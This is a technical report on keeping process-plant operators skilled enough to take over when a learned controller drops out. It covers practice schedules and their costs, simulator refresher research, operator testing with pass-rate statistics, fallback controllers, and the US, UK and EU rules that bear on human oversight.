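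The accounts of the five learned-controller deployments described earlier include no incident in which operators failed to take over after the controller was shed. This is only mildly reassuring, because the accounts omit how often the controllers were shed and what operators did next.

A perfect record would not prove much yet either. If five controllers each ran for three years and dropped out once every 2,000 hours, operators would have taken over about 66 times. Even if all 66 takeovers succeeded and were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 4.4%, the upper 95% confidence limit. Sheds during upsets test operators most, but there would be fewer of them, so their failure rate could be even higher.

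## Practice, displays and job design that keep operators able

The most direct way to prepare operators for a takeover is to have them run the unit by hand during normal operation. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. If managers found that idea laughable, she wrote, they would have to provide simulator practice instead. Many managers would object because the plant loses the controller's benefit while it is off.

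### What manual practice costs

Suppose the learned controller on the example column is worth $2 million a year more than manual operation. If that value is spread evenly over the year, each hour of manual operation costs about $228. Four operators share the board in 12-hour shifts.

| Schedule for switching the controller off | Hours off per year | Benefit lost per year | Manual hours per operator | Usual gap between sessions |
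|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour in each 12-hour shift | 730 | $167,000 | 182 | A few days |
| One week a quarter | 672 | $153,000 | 168 | 12 weeks |
| Four hours per operator each month | 192 | $44,000 | 48 | About a month |

The first two schedules cost nearly the same and give each operator nearly the same amount of practice, but they space it very differently. An operator who was on leave during one of the quarterly weeks would go 25 weeks without practice. If skill fades with a *τ* of three months, as supposed earlier, then after 12 weeks without practice operators have lost about 60% of what they would eventually lose, compared with about 28% after a month. If it fades as fast as the students' skill did in the debutaniser experiment, even a month between practice sessions is too long.

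Strobhar told Chemical Processing that no data yet show when operators need to practise. Because the students' skill fell so soon, he thought practising for a week at a time was not the best schedule and an hour in a shift might work better. He also said switching off advanced process control (APC) was very expensive training, but probably the only remedy available at the time.

An hour of manual control may be too short for a slow unit. On the example column, an operator who changes a setpoint at the start of the hour sees about 92% of the effect before the controller is switched back on. That is enough to learn from one move, but leaves no time to correct a mistake and watch the result. Two hours every second shift would take the same total time and allow a second move.

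Frequent sessions also cost more because the controller takes time to recover after each one. Suppose it needs an hour to bring the column back to its best operating point and delivers half its usual benefit in the meantime. One-hour sessions in every shift would then mean 730 restarts a year, raising the annual cost from $167,000 to $250,000. Two-hour sessions in every second shift would cost about $208,000 a year. The quarterly schedule has only four restarts, so its cost hardly changes.

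### Practising safely on a live unit

A controller may also leave the unit in a state that is hard to run by hand. Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues explain in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* that model predictive control (MPC) can hold a unit steadily at its most profitable limits. Operators would find it very difficult to run at five or ten limits at once, so they normally keep a larger safety margin.

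A plant should therefore restore some of that margin before a practice session. The rusty operator described earlier let the acetone's purity fall to 0.3 percentage points below the target within two hours. If the controller had been running only 0.2 points above the minimum customers accept, that drop would have made the product unsaleable. Raising the target to 0.5 points above the minimum beforehand would have kept the product saleable for those two hours, though it would have used some extra steam.

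Practice can also coincide with a real upset. If upsets take up 1% of running hours and occur independently of practice, then with an hour of practice in every shift, operators would be running the unit manually during about seven hours of upsets a year. Supervisors can reduce this overlap by starting practice only when the unit is steady and agreeing in advance when to switch the controller back on. A one-hour session is easy to postpone, but a week of practice each quarter has to continue through any upsets unless the plant abandons it.

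With these precautions, operators practise choosing and timing setpoint changes, but only in calm conditions. The meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues suggests that this may not fully prepare them for an upset.

Manual sessions may also help operators monitor the controller for the rest of the shift, because they interrupt a quiet watch, and interruptions reduced the vigilance decrement in the laboratory. They can also reveal problems masked by the controller. For example, the controller may have gradually cut the column's feed to compensate for a fouled condenser. An operator who takes over and restores the usual feed will see the cooling valve open almost fully, and can report the fouling while there is still time to plan a repair.

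An hour of practice on each of three units would take up a quarter of an operator's time in every 12-hour shift. A plant that assigns more units to each operator therefore has to provide a second person during practice or accept less practice.

### Drills for losing the control system

Switching off a learned controller leaves the screens and base layer working, but a cyberattack on a water utility could disable those too. Staff would then have to read local gauges, operate pumps and valves on site, and coordinate by radio. Practising only setpoint changes does not prepare operators for these tasks.

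Bainbridge warned that operators who are highly practised with computer displays may have major difficulties if they lose those displays in an emergency. One suggestion she called "ironic but sensible" was to wire the displays of the most important measurements directly to the instruments, and use software only for the details.

A drill can show whether a utility has enough people, as well as whether they know what to do. Suppose a utility has six pumping stations, and a field operator needs 25 minutes to travel to each one and adjust it. Two operators would need 75 minutes to adjust all six. If the smallest storage tank can run dry in 60 minutes, the utility needs a third operator, which would reduce the time to 50 minutes. Practising the adjustment at only one station wouldn't reveal the shortage.

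The utility can still rehearse most of this safely by taking one station off remote control at a time while the others run normally. It can then time the whole round without changing any settings. Staff would also need a paper record of normal flows, pressures and valve positions, since the computer that usually stores them might be unavailable. These drills take field operators away from other work, but they also prepare the utility for power and network failures not caused by an attack.

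### Refreshers on a simulated plant

Simulator practice doesn't interrupt production, so a plant can offer it more often. The best evidence on which kind of practice works comes from a group at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany that taught people to start up a simulated process and later tested what they had retained.

Kluge and Frank (2014), in *Counteracting skill decay*, compared four refreshers in two studies of 68 people each. In the first study, participants either practised the start-up procedure again or demonstrated that they could do it. Both refreshers helped them retain the skill, but the demonstration took more mental effort. In the second study, participants either rehearsed the procedure symbolically or took a test of their knowledge. Both groups retained the knowledge, but their skill declined moderately. Operators who can recite a procedure correctly may therefore still carry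 it out badly.

Symbolic rehearsal means visualising, writing down or drawing the steps of a task without performing them. In *Does skill retention benefit from retentivity and symbolic rehearsal?*, Kluge, Frank and colleagues (2016) compared two versions of it. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) summarise the group's earlier work as showing that symbolic rehearsal slows skill loss but is less effective than practising the skill itself or being tested on it.

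Frank and Kluge then compared practice, a skill test and symbolic rehearsal directly. They recruited 240 engineering students for three experiments on a simulated waste-water plant. The students had to open valves, switch on heaters and start a column in the right order within three or four minutes. In one experiment, the steps were always the same. In another, the last steps depended on a temperature. In the third, students had to run a second sequence alongside the first. They also had to check a tank level every 50 seconds.

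All the students trained for two hours in the first week. In the second week, three-quarters of them had a refresher of about 30 minutes. The practice group started the plant four times and could use the manual. The skill-test group had one attempt without help, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on it. The rehearsal group did computer exercises such as putting steps in order and finding errors. In the third week, everyone started the plant again without help. The table shows the mistakes they made as a share of all possible mistakes.

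| Refresher | Fixed steps | Steps that depend on a temperature | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Skill test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Across the three experiments, people who had a refresher made significantly fewer mistakes than people who had none. Practice worked better than the skill test, which did not differ significantly from symbolic rehearsal. In the experiment with temperature-dependent steps, the three refreshers together were not significantly better than none, although practice still worked better than the skill test.

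When steps depended on temperature, students in the skill-test and rehearsal groups made the same share of mistakes, but the skill-test group produced an average of 160 litres of purified gas and the rehearsal group less than one litre. Some mistakes evidently matter far more than others, so a plant that only counts errors could overlook one that stops production.

Practice did not prevent all the loss. When students had to run two sequences at once, the practice group's output fell from 435 litres after training to 294 in the third week, while output in the group without a refresher fell from 490 to 44. These figures exaggerate the loss in both groups because Frank and Kluge compared each student's best of four attempts after training with their first attempt in the third week. The comparison between the groups is fairer because they measured both groups the same way.

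Frank and Kluge suggest that a skill test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, but they list about 30 minutes for each refresher. A test would save a plant time if its operators needed only a few minutes for one attempt. Frank and Kluge's results make practice look like the better choice where mistakes have serious consequences.

All the participants were novices, and the gaps lasted weeks rather than months. They had to remember a start-up sequence, which is different from judging how far to move a setpoint on a slow column. The experiments support giving operators hands-on practice, but they don't show how often experienced operators need it.

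Experience may affect which refresher suits an operator. Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2022) reports, from a review of skill loss in high-risk industries, that less experienced employees benefit more from practical exercises than from purely mental repetition. A programme of quizzes and videos is therefore a poor fit for operators who have never run the unit by hand. Former manual operators may get more from it because they can recall doing the work.

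Field trials in chemical plants have begun only recently. In *What should I do now?*, Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) note that refresher training is well established in aviation and shipping, but that the chemical industry has no comparable standard. They used virtual reality to refresh the emergency skills of 24 trainee chemical technicians, who then made fewer errors and responded faster. In a second study, 45 people practised teamwork by playing a game on the job over three sessions. They conclude that both approaches could counteract skill loss. The studies were small, and neither dealt with running a unit after a learned controller drops out.

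In 2023, Strobhar said that the Center for Operator Performance would study three alternatives to switching APC off: simulator practice, short lessons and better APC graphics. The Center now had a way to measure the skill loss, so it could compare how much skill each remedy recovered with what it cost. It doesn't appear to have published any results.

In a later article, Chemical Processing's *Operator Training*, Strobhar writes that the Center's research found that dynamic simulation teaches a topic better than many years of experience. He gives no figures. The finding is also about learning a topic, so a plant can't use it to work out how much simulator practice would prevent skill fade.

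### What a simulator can and cannot teach

A plant doesn't always need an expensive simulator. Bainbridge thought a very primitive one could teach the basic behaviour of a process. For the example column, a program that calculates the gain, delay and speed of each response could teach an operator to wait for one move to take effect before making another. Still pictures of the control panel can help people recognise some faults, but only if the fault shows in the settled readings and operators can safely wait for them to settle. To learn to recognise a fault from how readings change, operators need a simulator that shows those changes over time.

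Operators need the most realistic equipment to practise fast responses. Bainbridge argued that they could "buy time" in moderately fast failures with responses practised until they take almost no thought. For the vessel in the earlier example, operators could rehearse cutting the feed until they did it by reflex. She cautioned that this requires frequent practice on a high-fidelity simulator, and enough knowledge of possible failures to be sure that the practised responses cover every type of failure.

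However, training on an inaccurate simulator can lead operators to misjudge how strongly the plant responds. Suppose lowering the top-tray temperature setpoint by 1 K raises purity by 0.5 percentage points in the simulator but by 0.8 in the real column. To raise purity by 0.8 points, an operator trained on the simulator would lower the setpoint by 1.6 K, and the real column would gain 1.28 points, an overshoot of 60%. Short periods of manual control on the live unit would reveal this error, so they remain useful even at plants with a good simulator.

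A learned controller can make simulator training for operators cheaper, because engineers may already have built a simulator to train the controller. But if operators practise on the same simulator, anything it omits will be missing from both the controller's training and theirs. If it leaves out a sticking reflux valve, the controller may handle that fault badly and the operator who takes over will never have practised it. Someone who knows the plant's history should therefore add faults that the controller did not train on, so that operators can practise handling them.

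Nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, and engineers may not know how the plant would behave in a predictable fault they have never seen. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies and surprising trainees with rare events that the trainer knows about. For example, the trainer might make the top-tray thermometer read 2 K low without telling the trainee, who would have to work out which instruments disagree. This is useful practice for other sensor faults too. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

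Strobhar reports that simulators have had mixed results in operator training. He blames most of the poor results on companies that bought a simulator without a programme for using it, so trainers used it badly or not at all. A programme also takes operators' time. If four operators each practise for four hours a month, at an assumed labour cost of $100 an hour, their time costs $19,200 a year. The plant would lose the $44,000 benefit if they practised for the same hours on the live unit, so the $24,800 difference could go towards the simulator and its upkeep.

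### Exercises in deciding what to do

Operators can practise some of the judgement they lose without touching any controls. Strobhar describes asking a first-year operator to show how he would respond to a momentary power failure. The operator hesitated and asked what he was supposed to do, so Strobhar suggested securing the fired heaters first. The operator probably needed to think through the situation before practising with the equipment.

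Several plants now use exercises in which a trainer describes an event, stops at a crucial point and asks for a decision. Trainees then compare their choice and reasons with an expert's. For the example column, the trainer might say that the pressure reading has risen for ten minutes and ask what to do. A novice might open the cooling valve immediately, while an expert might first check whether the temperatures also suggest higher pressure, because a faulty sensor would need a different response.

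Control Global's *How to Build a Better Operator* reports that the Center for Operator Performance and Klein Associates adapted military decision exercises for process plants and found them easy to run in occasional sessions of about an hour at the start of a shift. Chemical Processing's *ShadowBox KO’s Chemical Operator Skills Gaps* (2024) says that the Center, whose members include BASF, BP and Chevron, has since funded several projects by the research firm ShadowBox on training cognitive skills.

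These sessions cost little and let operators discuss upsets that no one could stage in the plant. They should help most with diagnosis and priorities, but they can't teach an operator to wait 70 minutes for purity to settle. Results for symbolic rehearsal suggest that short lessons and quizzes during a shift have the same limit and may preserve knowledge better than the skill of using it. A plant also has to record an expert's reasoning while it still employs one.

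### Displays that explain the controller's moves

Displays can help operators understand the controller while it is running and give them a better picture of the plant when the controller stops.

Guerlain and colleagues based the MPC Elucidator, their graphical display for operators, on two principles, drawing data so that people can see the important relationships directly (representation aiding) and arranging displays so that people can find and use them together (workspace management). For the refinery temperature described earlier, a designer could draw a bar spanning the limits of 400 and 600, mark the present value of 579.3, and add an arrow to the controller's target of 581.36. The operator could then see, without comparing four numbers, that the target was only slightly above the present value and within the limits.

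Guerlain and colleagues argue from this case study that good interface design can make advanced automation simpler to operate and easier to understand. That supports trying such a display, but it doesn't establish how much the display would improve operators' takeovers or whether it would help them retain manual skill.

Control rooms have been slow to adopt the idea. In 2021, Elnawawi and colleagues wrote that the problems the Elucidator addressed were still common almost two decades later. Popular MPC products often showed operators static tables and message logs. A literature search for "model predictive control" returned more than 20,000 journal articles from the previous four decades, but few discussed the everyday problems of the engineers and operators who use it.

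Their own tools concentrate on the limits that shape the controller's decisions, because changing one limit can reverse a move. Suppose that in warm weather the example column's cooling valve would have to open to 104%, 4 points past its maximum. If the controller may raise the column pressure by 0.05 bar, the valve needs to open 10 points less. That leaves 6 points to spare, and if each 1% increase in feed uses 2 points, the controller can raise the feed by 3%. But if an operator on the last shift clamped the pressure, the controller has to cut the feed by 2% instead.

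A display that marked the pressure as clamped and linked it to the feed would show the operator why the feed was falling. Elnawawi and colleagues also describe how engineers commissioning MPC pair each important variable with the one that normally controls it. A display could highlight where the limits in force differ from that normal pattern.

A learned controller may not calculate a target that a display can show, so the display might have to show a forecast from a simulator instead. Engineers could check that forecast against what happens, and would have to update the display whenever they retrained the controller. A plausible explanation that doesn't match how the controller computes its moves could be worse than none, because operators might trust it during a fault.

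Better displays can't replace practice. An operator can understand every move the controller makes and still misjudge how far to change a setpoint when it is off. Better displays could reduce the time operators need to learn the plant's state during a takeover, provided they stay available after the controller stops, when operators need them most.

### Decisions to leave with the operator

A plant can also keep some manual work in the operator's regular job. For example, the controller could manage four of the column's setpoints while the operator chooses the top-tray temperature. The operator would then keep making adjustments and seeing the results throughout the shift, without needing a separate practice session.

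If leaving the top-tray temperature to the operator gave up a tenth of the controller's benefit, it would cost $200,000 a year. That is more than the cost of running fully manually for an hour in every shift, before counting restarts. The operator would get much more practice with one setpoint but none with coordinating all five. Engineers would also have to train and test the policy with a person moving that setpoint, since a policy that learned to control all five might respond badly.

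A cheaper option is to ask for the operator's judgement before showing the controller's answer. When the feed changes, the operator could enter which way the top-tray setpoint should move and by how much, then see the controller's move. Five three-minute questions would take 15 minutes a shift and wouldn't reduce production. An operator who works 182 shifts a year would answer about 900.

Kerstholt and Passenier's experiment, in which some students had to enter values before receiving a diagnosis, gives some support to having operators predict the controller's moves. Bainbridge likewise argued that when people follow a computer's advice, they react more slowly than when they work out the actions themselves, and they get no practice in thinking about the problem. But predicting the controller's moves mainly teaches operators about the controller, so they still need to make some moves of their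 own.

Involving operators more can also make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system with computer assistance performed worse than one without it, because operators made the decisions anyway and had the extra work of checking the computer. The questions should therefore stop during an upset, and they should be rare enough that operators think about them rather than click through them.

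Operators may welcome the extra responsibility. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She saw this as a sign of how much people value their skill, partly because it assures them that they can take over. She also cites a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues in which operators with more varied activities reported a greater feeling of achievement. This correlation doesn't prove that giving a particular crew more decisions to make would leave them more satisfied or skilled.

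Which decisions a plant leaves to operators matters as much as how many. On the example column, letting the operator choose the reflux drum level would do little harm, because a few kilomoles either way hardly affect the product, but it would teach the operator almost nothing about controlling purity. Choosing the top-tray temperature teaches far more because mistakes affect the acetone's purity, and the plant has to accept some of those mistakes if it wants operators to learn from them.

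## Testing operators before widening the controller's authority

Practice is useful only if it leaves operators able to take over, and managers have to test them to find that out. A good time to test is just before each increase in the controller's authority. Managers usually hold a stage gate then anyway, which is a review where the rollout has to meet agreed criteria before it moves on.

### What a stage gate usually measures

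Most of the usual criteria for widening a controller's authority concern the controller. Imubit, which sells AI optimisation software to process plants, recommends starting in advisory mode, moving on as operators validate the suggestions, and closing the loop only after the software has shown its value for a sustained period. The company also recommends training operators to use the software, but doesn't mention checking whether they can still run the unit without it.

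Suppose the example column has spent three months in advisory mode and its managers are considering closed-loop authority. These invented results would probably persuade them:

| Criterion | Result after three months | What managers still don't know about the operators |
|---|---|---|
| Control quality | Purity varies 30% less than before | How much it would vary if they ran the column without advice |
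| Constraint violations | None | Whether they could bring the column back after one |
| Acceptance | Operators accepted 95% of recommendations | Whether they checked them |
| Uptime | Advice was available 98% of the time | How well they did in the other 2% |

The share of recommendations that operators accept can be a misleading measure of the operators. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations were bad. A careful operator who rejects exactly those 50 has the same 95% acceptance rate as a careless one who rejects 50 at random and so accepts about 47 of the bad ones.

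Operators are also likely to be more skilled at the gate than at any time afterwards, so a test then would probably overstate their later skill. If they score 90 out of 100 on a manual test at the gate, and their skill fades towards 60 with a *τ* of three months, they will fall below a pass mark of 80 after about five weeks. A single test before closed-loop running would therefore miss most of the decline.

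### When practice counts as lost time

Once the controller is in closed loop, managers often judge it by its uptime, the share of time it is in service. Dhaliwal warns in *Making APC Work* that an APC application can be online and still deliver little benefit. This can happen when its limits are clamped.

Published averages for uptime are old. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) gives 86% from a Shell survey and 77% from the consultancy Solomon's study of ethylene plants. It also reports that MPC and optimisers commonly lose half their original value within three years. These figures describe conventional controllers from two decades ago, so they are a poor guide to how a learned controller would perform. Dhaliwal's later article gives no newer average.

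A high uptime target also discourages practice. An hour of manual operation in every 12-hour shift limits uptime to 91.7%, even if the controller never fails. Four hours per operator each month limits it to 97.8%. A manager with a 99% target would miss it under either schedule, and could most easily raise uptime by cancelling the practice.

Plants can fix this by leaving planned practice out of the calculation:

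*adjusted uptime = hours in service / (total hours − planned practice hours)*

If the controller is off for 192 hours of practice and 60 hours of faults in a year, its ordinary uptime is 97.1% and its adjusted uptime, which doesn't count practice as downtime, is 99.3%. Supervisors would have to schedule the practice beforehand so that no one could relabel unplanned downtime as training.

Uptime targets can also make operators slower to shed a controller they suspect. An operator who waits ten minutes to be sure has used half the time available on the vessel in the takeover example. The adjusted figure doesn't solve this, so managers would also have to exclude sheds that an operator made in good faith, including those that proved unnecessary.

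### A proposed gate for operators

The operator gate set out below is a proposal assembled from research and older assessment methods, and it has no track record. Much of its structure comes from a method in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001), developed for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE had noticed that chemical sites were reducing their operating teams and was worried about how the sites would handle emergencies. The method has a site assess its present staffing arrangements, revise the planned change until it rates at least as well, and assess the result again within six months. The idea of timed demonstrations comes from the nuclear guide NUREG-1852.

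A plant should measure each operator's baseline manual skill in shadow mode, while operators still choose every setpoint. Each operator would handle a set of faults on a simulator without the learned controller. If an operator scores 85 then and 60 a year later, the plant has evidence of skill fade. Without the first score, the plant couldn't tell whether 60 was a decline. People who join later have no baseline, so they should have to reach the same pass mark as everyone else before they run the board alone.

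In the test that decides whether to widen its authority, the learned controller would run the simulated unit and then drop out during an upset. Operators shouldn't know when this will happen, and in some sessions nothing should fail, because people who expect a failure watch more closely than they would on a normal shift. Brabazon and Conlin advise choosing the worst cases for both consequences and operator workload. HSE says that upsets and emergencies may need more rigorous training and competency arrangements than daily operation. But an hour at a simulator can't reproduce months of watching a controller that works, so real takeovers will probably go somewhat worse than the tests.

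The test needs separate scores for time, stability and correct shutdown. On the vessel, which starts at 50% full and trips 20 minutes after the controller is shed, the pass marks might be:

| Score | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time | Makes the right first move within 12 minutes |
| Stability | Keeps the level below 85%, then holds it between 40% and 60% for half an hour |
| Correct shutdown | Shuts down if the outflow valve has jammed, and keeps running if it still works |

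The operator in the takeover example, who needed 17 minutes to make the right move, would fail on response time. Operators should have to pass all three scores, because averaging them would let a fast response make up for a wrong move. The shutdown score also has to count both unnecessary shutdowns and failures to shut down when needed. Otherwise an operator could pass by shutting down every time, or by never doing so.

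Everyone who may run the board should take the test, including those who only cover for absent colleagues. If three crews average 90 and the fourth averages 50, a plant judged on its overall average of 80 could pass even though the crew on a quarter of its shifts couldn't take over. On Brabazon and Conlin's training scale, sites earn credit for requiring covering operators to spend a minimum time at the controls each month.

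Retests should begin soon after the controller gets its new authority, since nobody knows how fast experienced operators lose skill. But each retest is also practice, so frequent retests would hide some of the loss. A plant with 20 operators could retest five after one month, five after three, five after six and five after twelve. Each group would then have its first retest after a different gap, without practice from earlier retests. Groups of five give only rough estimates, and some operators would wait a year, so managers should bring the later retests forward if the early groups do badly.

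Managers also need to agree beforehand what happens when a crew fails a test. They could return the controller to narrow limits or advisory mode on that crew's shifts and add an experienced operator. The crew would then get more practice with someone there to help. People outside the controller project should mark the tests, since the project team has a reason to want a pass.

### What 29 passes would show

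If each takeover succeeds with probability *p* and the results are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *pⁿ*. With a true success rate of 90%, operators would pass 28 tests in a row 5.2% of the time and 29 in a row 4.7% of the time. A plant therefore needs 29 passes without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that operators succeed at least 90% of the time. The same calculation gives the numbers for other claims:

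| Success rate the plant wants to claim | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

The plant has to choose the number of tests and permitted failures in advance. If it keeps testing until it gets 29 passes in a row, it will eventually succeed even with poor operators.

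This standard would also reject many good crews. Crews that succeed 95% of the time have only a 23% chance of passing 29 tests in a row, and those that succeed 99% of the time have a 75% chance. A plant could instead allow one failure in 46 tests and make the same claim while rejecting fewer good crews.

The hardest condition to meet is that the test results be independent. Suppose 14 of a plant's 20 operators can always take over and the other six never can, so 70% of takeovers would succeed. If managers pick five operators at random and test each six times, there is a 13% chance that all five are capable and pass all 30 tests. If the 30 takeovers were independent, with the same success rate, the chance of 30 passes would be about one in 44,000.

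Real operators differ less sharply, but the results of one person's tests still tend to resemble each other. Statisticians correct for this approximately with

*effective number of tests = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]*

where *N* is the total number of tests, *m* is the number per operator and *ρ* measures how alike one operator's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The table assumes a *ρ* of 0.5 and 30 passes without a failure.

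| Who takes the 30 tests | Effective number | Success rate the plant can claim with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 operators, once each | 30 | At least 90% |
| 15 operators, twice each | 20 | At least 86% |
| 10 operators, three times each | 15 | At least 82% |
| 5 operators, six times each | 8.6 | At least 71% |

Operators' results can still be linked when more people are tested. If all 30 operators face the same fault, they may tell each other about it, and their success is weak evidence that they can handle other faults. If the simulator responds too weakly to setpoint changes, as in the earlier training example, all 30 may pass and then overshoot on the real column.

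Only an operator's first test after months of closed-loop running shows how well they take over when out of practice. If the four operators who share the example column each took 29 tests with different faults, the results would provide evidence about each of them, but most would show how they perform when in practice, because the first few tests would restore their skills. Retesting every six months would give eight first-test results a year, so reaching 29 would take more than three and a half years, and all the results would come from the same four people.

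A company could pool results from units where operators do similar work. For a single unit, the test is more useful for finding operators who can't take over than for proving that everyone can. If the true success rate were 70%, testing four operators once each would reveal at least one failure 76% of the time.

### Units that nobody can run by hand

Testing may also show that no realistic amount of training would be enough. Strobhar told Chemical Processing that each company has to decide whether its operators are skilled enough to take over when APC goes down. If they aren't, as at the complex batch plants he described, the plant needs a planned alternative, such as an automatic safe shutdown or a simpler controller that takes over when the learned one goes offline.

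Planning to shut down when the controller drops out means accepting the cost before the controller goes into service. If the example column's controller drops out once every 2,000 hours, or about 4.4 times a year, and each shutdown costs $150,000 in lost production and restarting, the shutdowns will cost about $657,000 a year. That is about a third of the controller's assumed $2 million benefit. At about $457,000 per shutdown, the benefit would disappear. A manager who hasn't agreed to this cost may press operators to keep the unit running by hand, which the plan was meant to avoid.

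Skilled people still have to restart the unit after a shutdown, but they can work from a known state, with a procedure and usually without a time limit. Like the exception Bainbridge allowed, the plan suits units that are cheap to stop, which rules out many large continuous ones.

A fallback controller keeps the unit running at lower profit. For the column, it might cut the feed to 80% and move the temperatures gradually to setpoints that engineers have tested. A plant that previously used MPC could keep it as the fallback. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, advises plants to provide failsafe mechanisms of this kind, which return AI-enabled processes to traditional automation or manual operation, and to set thresholds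 at which that happens.

The fallback has to work when the learned controller fails, but the two may depend on the same sensors and valves. The fallback also relies on the base layer of control loops, which may be in worse condition than anyone realises. Oil & Gas Journal cites studies in which 40% to 80% of a plant's basic loops could be significantly improved. Engineers should therefore switch to the fallback regularly, including with one important sensor missing. If the fallback can't control the plant without that sensor, the plant still needs either an operator who can or a shutdown.

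### What rules and official guidance require

The main US, British and EU rules for process plants and their controllers don't expressly require operators to show they can run a unit with the learned controller off. Several come close, and a plant could add that requirement to procedures it already has to follow, as a condition for widening the controller's authority.

The US federal rule *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR) applies to sites with listed chemicals above set amounts, and to many with at least 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid in one place. It requires a written procedure for managing changes to technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before a change, the employer must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, and any new procedures it requires. The employer must also train affected operators before starting up the changed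 part of the process. The Environmental Protection Agency has a rule on managing change with nearly the same wording, which J. J. Keller Compliance Network reproduces.

Giving a learned controller closed-loop authority would very probably count as a change under this wording. Widening its limits later is easier to mistake for routine tuning, although it may reduce the operator's practice more. Dhaliwal reports that plants sometimes overlook formal management of change for APC.

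The US rule also requires refresher training at least every three years, or more often if necessary, and a record of how the employer verified that each person understood the training. If skill fades within months, operators could lose it long before their next refresher. A written test could satisfy the rule without detecting that loss, as Kluge and Frank's second study suggests. The rule's hazard analysis must cover human factors, so a plant could use it to assess whether operators could take over, but the rule doesn't require the plant to time them.

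According to *Assessing the Safety of Process Operation Staffing Arrangements* (Conlin and Brabazon, 2001), companies in Britain covered by the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations must demonstrate that their safety arrangements are adequate, including the staffing of process operations. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) counts changed roles and responsibilities among the organisational changes that can affect major hazards. A company might therefore need to assess how a learned controller affects the control room even if it keeps the same number of operators.

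HSE's *Human factors* page lists Brabazon and Conlin's method as essential guidance for assessing staffing before and after a change. An assessment team works through eight sets of yes-or-no questions about detecting, diagnosing and recovering from an incident. One compares the longest time an operator might be away from the control room with the shortest time in which a situation could become unrecoverable. The team also grades the site on twelve scales. The second-highest grade for training requires every operator to have regular training and assessment on major hazards, using a simulator or a desktop exercise.

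This is the nearest British equivalent to an operator gate, but a site can earn that grade by having operators talk through an emergency at a table. The method also concentrates on major hazards, so it might not cover a takeover that threatened only product quality. The Energy Institute's *Safe Staffing Arrangements* (2004), a user guide to the method, adds a scale for automated plants because companies had asked how to apply the method to such plants. According to the guide, HSE wants companies to use the method or something equally effective, so a company could propose timed tests instead.

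In the US, eCFR's *Control room management* requires hazardous-liquid pipeline companies to train control-room staff with a simulator or tabletop exercise to recognise abnormal conditions, including several that occur together or in sequence. At least once a year, companies must also test a communication plan that would let them operate the pipeline manually and safely. That test could show that the right people can reach each other by radio, but it doesn't require each member of the control-room staff to show that they can keep the pipeline stable.

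The guidance from CISA and its partners is the most specific about AI. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It recommends training to maintain their operating skills, such as practice in checking the AI's output against other sensors. It also advises limiting AI's active control without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. CISA says human oversight helps keep people trained for an emergency, but this is true only if operators make some decisions themselves rather than just approving the AI's.

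The guidance describes how to test the AI in stages, beginning away from the live plant, but it includes no corresponding test for operators. It is entirely voluntary, as is CISA's fact sheet *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*. WaterISAC, a security information service for water utilities, lists practising and maintaining the ability to operate systems manually among the fact sheet's recommendations.

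Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on them, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so these duties could apply to some learned controllers at utilities but may not apply to one that optimises an acetone column.

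These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as utilities, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Even once they do apply, a utility could show that its operators know how to stop a controller without showing that they can run the plant afterwards.

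US railway rules require more. The rules for fully automatic trains, in the January 2025 text published by FindLaw, require railroads to maintain engineers' manual skills. Engineers must start and stop trains by hand on an appropriate number of trips. They must also drive manually for a four-hour work period, spend at least four hours driving in a simulator, or use another method that the regulator approves. For staff who direct trains from a control office, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Training specific to control office personnel* requires operational testing and periodic exercises or simulations of a train-control failure. A process-plant rule could copy both requirements, but it would need pass marks as well as hours, because four hours at the controls doesn't show that an operator could handle an upset.
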